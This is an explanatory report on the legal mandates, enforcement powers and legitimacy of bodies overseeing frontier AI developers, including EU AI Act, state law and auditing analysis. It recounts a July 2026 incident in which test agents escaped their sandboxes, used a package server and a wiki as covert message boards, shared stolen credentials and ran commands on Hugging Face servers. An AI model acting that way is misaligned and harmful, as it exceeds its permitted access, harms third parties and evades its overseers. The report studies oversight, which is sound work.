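# Legitimacy and Enforcement Power of Bodies Overseeing Frontier AI Developers

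## The bodies that oversee frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. An overseer is any body outside such a company that checks or constrains it, with or without legal power. Overseers include regulators, state law officers, government laboratories, non-profit researchers and consulting firms. They differ a good deal in what they may demand from developers and what they get. An incident in July 2026 involved several of them at once.

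That month OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. The models ran as agents, which choose and carry out their own sequences of actions. They had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran inside "sandboxes" meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on their tasks turned an internal software-package server into a message board, reached the internet through it, and searched for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them shared 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the next day agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. California's lawyers later alleged that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according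 to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, with more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's log. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI says its own security alert came on 19 July and that it discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. It notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

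California disputes part of this. The California Attorney General's Office writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. But OpenAI (2026) wrote in its notice of 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. These accounts conflict, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI gives more exact dates, but they come from its own records.

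Between 16 and 20 July, nobody could in practice have demanded answers, whatever the law allowed, because they would not have known whom to ask. By OpenAI's account, even OpenAI did not yet know that the attacker was its own. The early signs were inside the company. In late May, one internal team had noticed an agent using the message board, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the board was.

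On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI had briefed them before its incident became public, and that Anthropic had done the same over its own models' break-ins at three companies (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If the officials had the order right, OpenAI told them of its role within about a day of finding the link. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, required a report of OpenAI's incident, so OpenAI may have been doing its duty. But the Commission could not have forced OpenAI to report, because its enforcement powers over such companies began only on 2 August.

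American states acted next, first with letters and then with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and the California Attorney General's Office announced another at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had already published 91 pages on how the agents behaved. These groups had no power to compel OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI had invited them and limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its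 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The earliest answers went to a public body that did not yet have the power to compel them and to two private bodies that have never had that power. Legal power still matters, because a company that volunteers information also chooses what to share. But knowing an overseer's powers is not enough to predict what it will find out.

### The kinds of overseer

A regulator is a public body with the legal power to apply rules to developers. The clearest example is the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. It first used its new powers on 29 August 2026, when it sent requests for information, which are formal and binding demands for documents or answers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security and outside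 evaluation, and the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider.

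A state attorney general is the chief law officer of an American state and relies mostly on general laws that predate AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He cannot order the company to change its practices himself, so he is asking a judge to do so (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

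The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the national consumer-protection agency of the United States. It has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency compel documents and written reports and act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act; civil penalties mostly apply when a company violates an existing order or a specific rule.

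Government testing institutes are public bodies too, but they work more like laboratories. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It had tested GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI cited the results in July as evidence that such models could sustain long cyber operations. The tests concerned the model's capabilities, not whether OpenAI's sandbox would contain it. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, which signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute.

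Private evaluators test models or investigate their behaviour. METR is a non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, and Apollo Research concentrates on whether models deceive the people supervising them. Anyone can test a public product, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to do anything beyond that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically grant this permission through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It also notes that developers can substantially influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

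Auditors have a narrower role in principle. They check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard and report a conclusion, as an accountant does with a set of books. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. The nearest commercial example is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has named as its first "embedded evaluator". Accenture staff will work inside Anthropic, with access that Anthropic compares to an employee's. Accenture is only loosely an auditor for now because, as Anthropic concedes, nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

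The table compares these bodies. "Inspect models" means testing a model or examining its internals in ways no customer could.

| Body | Demand information? | Inspect models? | Stop a release? | Impose a fine? | Basis of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (through the Commission) | Yes, by binding request | Yes, by its own evaluation | Yes, in the EU market | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Law |
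| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | No testing role; can subpoena evidence | Only through a court | Only through a court; seeks $2,500 per violation from OpenAI | Law |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by compulsory order | No testing role; can compel evidence | Only through legal proceedings | Mostly for breach of an existing order or rule | Law |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | Consent |
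| US CAISI | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | Consent |
| METR | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | Consent |
| Apollo Research | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | Consent |
| Accenture | No | If the developer agrees | No | No | Consent, under a contract that Anthropic pays for |

Only the AI Office has a yes in every column, and even that needs qualifying. The power to stop a release, apparently the strongest in the table, would have been of little use in the July incident, because OpenAI described the most capable model involved as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is now investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

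### Mandate, enforcement, influence and legitimacy

Much of the argument about these bodies runs together four things that can come apart, and a restaurant kitchen is enough to separate them.

An overseer's legal mandate is the set of powers and duties that the law gives it. For example, a food inspector's mandate includes the right to enter a kitchen and close it, whether or not she uses that right.

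Enforcement means using legal power to make someone comply or to penalize them for not complying. The inspector enforces the rules when she fines the owner or locks the door.

An overseer's influence is the difference between what a developer does and what it would have done without the overseer. If a developer would have run a safety test anyway, an order to run it has no influence on that decision, even if the developer complies.

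Legitimacy is an overseer's entitlement to be obeyed or relied on, though people also use the word for the belief that an overseer has that entitlement. If a health inspector takes money from a restaurant's competitor, she keeps her badge and may well scare the restaurant's owner into fixing his drains, but she is no longer entitled to his obedience.

An overseer can have a mandate without influence, or influence without a mandate, as restaurant oversight illustrates. An inspector who orders new drains, and gets them from an owner who would never otherwise have paid for them, has a strong mandate and strong influence. A colleague with identical powers visits once in ten years and phones beforehand, and the kitchen stays as it was. A newspaper critic has no powers, yet the owner replaces his chef after one bad review. A diner who fills in a comment card that nobody reads has neither a mandate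 nor influence.

The same four cases are harder to identify among AI developers, because judging influence requires knowing what a company would otherwise have done, and often only the company knows that.

The AI Office is the best candidate for a body with both a strong mandate and strong influence. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about another case, in which agents had used a German developers' wiki as a notice board from 11 May to 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The possibility of a fine may well have prompted OpenAI's report, but the company had also briefed the Commission in July, before any fine was possible, so the report alone does not prove this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*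 quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had sent no formal report on a further incident, known as RubyGems, although it was in contact with the Office. That omission may have an innocent explanation, because it is not entirely clear from the law how serious an incident has to be before the duty to report applies.

California presents itself as an overseer with a strong mandate that has obtained little information from OpenAI. Its lawyers write that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Bonta's office also complains that the company has left its detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. This is one party's account of its opponent, and OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively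 with the office and would continue to. According to the complaint, OpenAI also made a significant disclosure to the state, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the state does not know what most of those incidents were.

Hugging Face is an unusual example of influence without a mandate, because it was not an oversight body and had no authority over OpenAI. If California's account of the events of July is correct, OpenAI learned about its runaway agents because Hugging Face, their victim, told it, and Hugging Face's influence was very large. If OpenAI's account is correct, an internal alert would have started the investigation anyway, and Hugging Face's disclosure mainly helped the company trace the agents' activity.

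The letter from the 15 states comes closest to mere feedback. Its signatories had a mandate, but the letter could not compel anyone to act. Alabama, which had joined the coalition, issued its subpoena in the same month, presumably because it had received no satisfactory reply.

A body can also have a mandate without enforcing it. From 2 to 28 August, the AI Office held all the powers listed in its row of the table but formally used none of them. Enforcement, in turn, may not change what a company does. If the company treats fines as a running cost, it can pay them and continue as before.

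Legitimacy is distinct from both legal power and influence over a developer, as the dispute over embedded evaluators shows. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The objection concerns whether others should rely on what a firm in this position reports. It would stand even if Anthropic followed every recommendation the firm made, and it is not about legal power, which the evaluators who signed the letter also lack.

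## What a legal mandate contains

A legal mandate is easier to look up than influence or legitimacy because legislatures write it down. But a mandate has several parts, and an overseer can hold some and lack others, so it is seldom useful to ask only whether a body "has powers".

A legal mandate defines the overseer's jurisdiction, meaning which companies, models and events it may deal with. It also places duties on the developer, such as testing a model or reporting an accident. It may give the overseer powers to demand information, to inspect and test models, and to order changes or stop a release. A developer that disobeys faces sanctions, usually fines. A court can review the overseer's decisions and overturn them.

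If a mandate lacks one part, the other parts are weaker. A duty to report accidents achieves little if nobody can check whether the developer left one out. A right to test models is worth little if the developer can refuse without penalty, and a large fine deters little if the overseer can't gather the evidence to justify it. Court review restrains the overseer, but it also makes the other powers more important, because an overseer that expects a judge to review its decision needs evidence that it often can't get without them. None of these parts helps if the event is outside the overseer's jurisdiction.

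### The EU AI Act, part by part

According to European Commission guidance, the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. The strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), as the Commission explains in its questions and answers on the Act's Code of Practice. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk, for example because of what they can do or how many people use them.

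The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI therefore has a fair argument that the Act does not cover its internal prototype, the most capable model in the July incident. But the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the Act's safety duties, includes risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also treats models in internal use as covered if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes code for a developer's public products might well qualify, but a prototype taking an internal exam probably would not, unless what it does during the exam counts.

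The duties come in two layers, and the first, in the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of freely licensed open-source models are exempt from the duties to keep documentation and inform those companies, unless the model has systemic risk.

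Article 55 adds four more duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk and no deadline in days for reports, so the Commission has to work out what the duties require in each case and be ready to defend its answer in court.

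The European Commission can start checking whether a provider is complying by requesting information. *Article 91* lets it ask for the documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must specify the information wanted, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A provider remains responsible for anything its lawyers leave out. Having to specify the information protects companies from open-ended searches, but it gives an advantage to whichever side knows what information exists. Officials who had never heard of the agents' message board could hardly have asked for its logs. They could have asked for a list of all incidents, but the list would have depended on what OpenAI counted as an incident.

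A scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to investigate a model. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent experts whose tasks include warning the AI Office of systemic risks. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the votes of at least a simple majority of the members, which means 31 experts if every seat is filled. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't demand anything from a developer directly, but it can ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf.

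The EU AI Act differs most from other laws on frontier AI in its inspection powers. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance when the answers to its requests were insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if no request has failed. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a later law, sets out how much access the Office gets. It allows the Commission to demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are in effect the model itself) and the infrastructure that hosts them. The Commission can demand any level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track its tests, so that the company can't see what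 the inspectors are looking for. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

If the European Commission finds something wrong, *Article 93* lets it "request" measures from the provider, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there), to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider may instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding.

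Article 93 lets the Commission order providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To order a provider to make a model safer, the Commission has to use its power to demand risk reduction, which applies only where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If the Commission lacked the staff or access for a good evaluation, it would therefore struggle to order a safety fix, even if the model looked alarming from outside.

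The Commission could still fine the provider for breaching Article 55. It could also restrict the model, and Article 93 does not expressly make that power depend on an evaluation. But it would be strange if the Commission could take a model off the market more easily than it could order the provider to fix it, and the provider's lawyers would surely say so.

In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislature never granted, because none of Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 mentions interim measures, and under EU law an implementing regulation can specify how an act applies but cannot add to it.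 Article 101 also lists no separate fine for disobeying an interim order, although the Commission can still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act borrows providers' procedural rights from an older EU regulation on product checks. That regulation requires an authority to give reasons for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally allow at least ten working days for a response. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see more of the file under strict confidentiality terms.

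The fines are the heaviest in any of the frontier AI laws discussed here. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for refusing access or giving a misleading answer, as well as for breaking the main duties. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction to review the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it.

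Investigations of complex systems can be slow, and the implementing regulation allows for this. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### Older models and the voluntary Code

Some models are not yet subject to the whole scheme. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Providers of newer models were bound by the duties at once, but no regulator could punish a breach until the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes a year of technical dialogues with providers, and it still prefers such dialogues as a first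 step.

Because the Act's duties are so broad, independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter details how a provider might meet Article 55. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

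Signing the Code is voluntary, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) confirms that a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Code creates no duties beyond the Act's, so breaking a promise in the Code does not by itself break the law. Following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act either. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that signatories get no "presumption of conformity", the legal assumption that a company complies unless someone shows otherwise. Under Article 53, a company gets that presumption only if it follows a harmonised standard, which is a formal European technical standard that the Commission has requested.

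But the Code does have legal effects. A provider can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow it. A provider that stays out, such as Meta, must show that it complies some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission must also take into account any commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

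### California, Illinois and New York

American states have created much smaller mandates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model. By default, every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses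 an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The July attack might not meet the law's narrow definition of such an incident, which covers four kinds of event. The first is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is stealing or tampering with a model's weights, if this causes death or injury. That leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It is arguable whether agents that turned a package server into a message board were deceiving OpenAI. The narrow definition may be one reason California's lawsuit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law.

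SB 53 does not give the state the EU's powers to evaluate models or order their withdrawal. The state receives what developers send, and the Attorney General must use general investigative powers to get more. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. One violation therefore costs at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class, and at most 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Penalties for several violations would add up, but the law does not specify how to count violations.

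The California legislature chose a weaker version of the bill. According to a State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and made assessments of internal models confidential.

Illinois and New York have followed California's model, with some differences. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the Illinois requirement for a yearly independent third-party audit of the developer's compliance, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement in the United States. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in stages. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the provisions on disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start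 on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits start a year later. Incident reports go to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced the penalties and deadline shown below and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

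| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2028 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes, from January 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
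| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws form a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto one, because developers offer the same models in every state, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first reading seems closer for the main duties, since a developer that writes one good framework and reports every incident within the shortest deadline should satisfy most of what all three laws require, with the Illinois audit as the main exception.

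In all three states, the attorney general has to persuade a court before a developer pays anything. In the EU, the Commission imposes the fine itself and a court reviews it afterwards. The American arrangement gives developers a judge's protection earlier, but a state with little evidence may never obtain a penalty.

### Powers without a frontier AI law

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices in any industry. The agency considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose.

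This test could let the agency enforce a voluntary safety pledge. Suppose a developer states on its website that outside experts test every model for cyber risks before release, then releases a model that no outside expert has tested. The statement is specific and false, and a hospital choosing a supplier might well have relied on it. A claim to "take safety seriously" is too vague to be false in the same way. A pledge about future conduct is even harder to enforce, because circumstances change. The agency would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep the pledge, or kept advertising it after abandoning it.

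The agency has done something similar with privacy policies, which companies also write themselves. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order requiring regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The agency's power to act against deception can therefore produce a strong mandate over one company, though usually only after that company has misled people. The agency also can't use this power to decide what a developer promises, and the power poses little risk to a developer that promises nothing about safety.

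SB 53 contains a more specific prohibition. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. California does not need to show that consumers relied on the statement, and it can seek a penalty for the first offence. A developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

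The United Kingdom has no statute for frontier developers either, but some British regulators have strong powers over particular subjects. The data protection regulator, for example, can demand information, inspect a company, order changes and impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which the company can appeal to a tribunal. This is close to a complete mandate, but it covers only personal data. The regulator could investigate if an AI agent escaped its sandbox and copied medical records, but not if the agent attacked a power station without touching anyone's data.

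Proposals in Congress for a federal law, including the FRONTIER Act and a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, do not add to any overseer's mandate unless they become law. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed when the new one, elected in November 2026, convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A federal standard could have legal effects in California even if it carried no penalty of its own. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules or guidance on incident reporting that are at least roughly as strict as the state's requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated federal standard instead, and it violates California law if it fails to do so. Congress might also override state laws altogether.

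### A safety policy that the developer can rewrite

SB 53's requirement that a large developer follow its own framework is hard to classify. It is a legal duty, because a breach can cost the developer $1 million, but the developer writes the framework and may change it.

Suppose a developer's framework says it will not sell any model with dangerous cyber skills until an outside evaluator has tested it, and a new model turns out to have those skills. If the developer releases the model without the test, it violates its framework and the Attorney General can sue. But if it deletes the condition in the morning and releases the model that afternoon, it appears to comply with SB 53. The law requires the developer to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, and nothing in the text keeps the old version in force until then. The public might learn of the change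 weeks after the model went on sale.

The law requires a developer's framework to cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and handles the risks of internal use. The framework must contain actual protocols, not just statements of intent. The developer must describe its "approach" to each topic, but the law sets no minimum for how cautious that approach must be, so two companies could both comply even if one accepts ten times the risk of the other.

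Defenders of the law can fairly reply that it was meant to produce transparency. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily but did not all report consistently or in enough detail. Under SB 53, a company that drops a safeguard has to give a public reason, and a materially misleading reason may be illegal. This constrains a company that cares about its reputation. But California can still only hold developers to the commitments they currently make, with no power to decide what those commitments should be.

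Under Article 55 of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider in Europe can rewrite its internal policy as often as it likes without changing its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But that duty is vague, so the Commission has to show that a company's efforts fell short of it, whereas California's lawyers can compare a company's conduct with a written sentence.

### An audit without a standard

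A duty to undergo an audit seems firmer because someone else does the checking, but how firm it is depends on two sets of rules that normally already exist for financial audits. Accounting rules determine what correct books look like, and auditing rules determine how much evidence the auditor must examine before signing. A law requiring an AI audit can leave out the equivalents of either or both.

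An auditor needs an independent standard to judge the developer against. In Illinois the auditor checks compliance with the law, and one of the law's main demands is that developers adopt a safety framework, which they write themselves. If a company writes a lax framework and follows it perfectly, the auditor can report full compliance.

Unless the law or a rule made under it specifies how deep an audit must go, the word "compliant" can describe very different amounts of work. If a framework requires cyber tests before each release, one auditor might read the policy, see a test report in the file and sign off. Another might get access to the model, repeat the tests and interview the staff who ran the originals. Both may reach the same conclusion in the same words, and a state official who receives only the conclusion can't tell which audit was thorough. Without a required depth, she can easily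 penalize a developer that commissions no audit but would struggle to penalize one that commissions a shallow audit.

The same vagueness lets developers choose an auditor partly on price. Even a developer with nothing to hide has reason to prefer the quicker and cheaper of the two firms. Professional standards may eventually fix this problem, as they did in accounting.

In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 provided for the state to designate private bodies that could certify AI models, and AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors. A register would help the state identify auditors and the public complain about them. It would not by itself determine what an auditor has to examine, so a registered firm could still sign off after only reviewing documents.

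## From legal power to enforcement

A statutory penalty influences a developer's behavior only if the developer thinks it might have to pay. Overseers depend on that expectation because they could not take every company to court over every breach. Two theories of why companies comply have shaped most thinking about enforcement. Deterrence theory focuses on the size and likelihood of the penalty, while responsive regulation focuses on how a regulator escalates from mild measures to harsh ones.

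### Deterrence

The economist Gary Becker gave deterrence theory its modern form in a 1968 essay on crime and punishment. He treated breaking a rule as a gamble. A company gains an amount G by breaking the rule. With probability p, an overseer discovers the breach, proves it and imposes a penalty F. A company that cares only about money will comply if the penalty it expects is at least as large as the gain:

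p × F ≥ G

If a factory saves €100,000 by dumping waste in a river, and inspectors catch one in ten such factories, the fine has to be at least €1 million to deter dumping. The regulator could hire more inspectors instead, but raising the fine costs it almost nothing. But once fines reach the legal maximum, the regulator can deter more breaches only by catching more of them.

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of a developer's turnover in the preceding year. A developer that turned over $20 billion last year could be fined at most $600 million. If it now earns revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year, it takes in that much about every three days.

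These figures are illustrative, though press reports put OpenAI close to them. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported the $70 billion figure in September 2026, citing unnamed sources. Both are run rates, which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year, whereas the fine depends on the turnover in a company's accounts. A fast-growing company's year-end run rate is higher than its turnover for that year, so OpenAI's true maximum fine in 2026 was probably below $600 million.

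Whether a maximum fine of $600 million deters a developer depends on what the developer gains from the breach. Suppose a safety evaluation would delay a new model by two weeks, and the model would raise the company's annual revenue of $70 billion by a fifth. The delay would cost about $540 million in sales. If half of that is profit, the company gains about $270 million by skipping the evaluation, and the maximum fine deters it only if the chance of paying is at least 45%. That is a high chance for a breach that happens inside the company. If the Commission would realistically impose only a third of the maximum for a first offence, the fine would be $200 million, which is less than the gain even if the company were certain to pay it.

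The cap may rise while the Commission investigates. In EU competition law, which has a similar rule, the "preceding" year is normally the one before the decision, not the one before the breach. If courts read the AI Act the same way, the cap on a fine imposed in 2028 would depend on the accounts for 2027, by which time the developer might be several times larger. But a company racing to release a model may not worry much about a fine that is two years away.

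The cost of an order to withdraw a model depends instead on current sales. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of the developer's revenue and the Commission orders all the developer's models off the market there. The company would lose about $38 million a day, and after 16 days it would have lost more than the maximum fine. An order against a single model would cost less, because many customers would switch to the company's other models. Withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so the Commission has reason to hesitate, and the developer may doubt that it will act.

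State penalties are tiny by comparison. The table shows how long the same developer, with annual revenue of $70 billion, takes to bring in enough to cover each one.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act fine | $600 million | 3 days |
| Illinois or New York, later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| California SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| California Unfair Competition Law, per violation | $2,500 | 1 second |

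The table makes penalties look somewhat smaller than they are, because they can add up across many violations and because revenue is not profit. But a developer of this size that considered only penalties would still largely ignore the state laws. The calculation leaves out companies' other reasons to comply, such as customers who read about lawsuits, investors who dislike them, and managers who prefer to obey the law.

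### Responsive regulation

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed the main alternative in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases begin and end. Warnings come next, then fines, and the power to put a company out of business is at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the company resists and comes back down if it cooperates.

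On this theory, a polite letter can work if the company believes that the regulator will escalate. To make that believable, the regulator needs intermediate steps that it could plausibly take soon, as well as a severe final sanction. If its only option besides a letter is to close the company, it is unlikely to do so over a late report, and the company knows this.

The EU can escalate enforcement in steps, from informal talks through requests for information and model evaluations to fines and sales restrictions. An American attorney general can send a letter or a subpoena without a judge, but needs a judge for almost any stronger step. The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it lacks one of the most useful intermediate steps.

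The two theories are compatible. If a regulator has only ever sent letters, companies have little reason to expect a high p, however large F may be. A single fine against one company can raise the p that all the others expect.

### The AI Office's first requests

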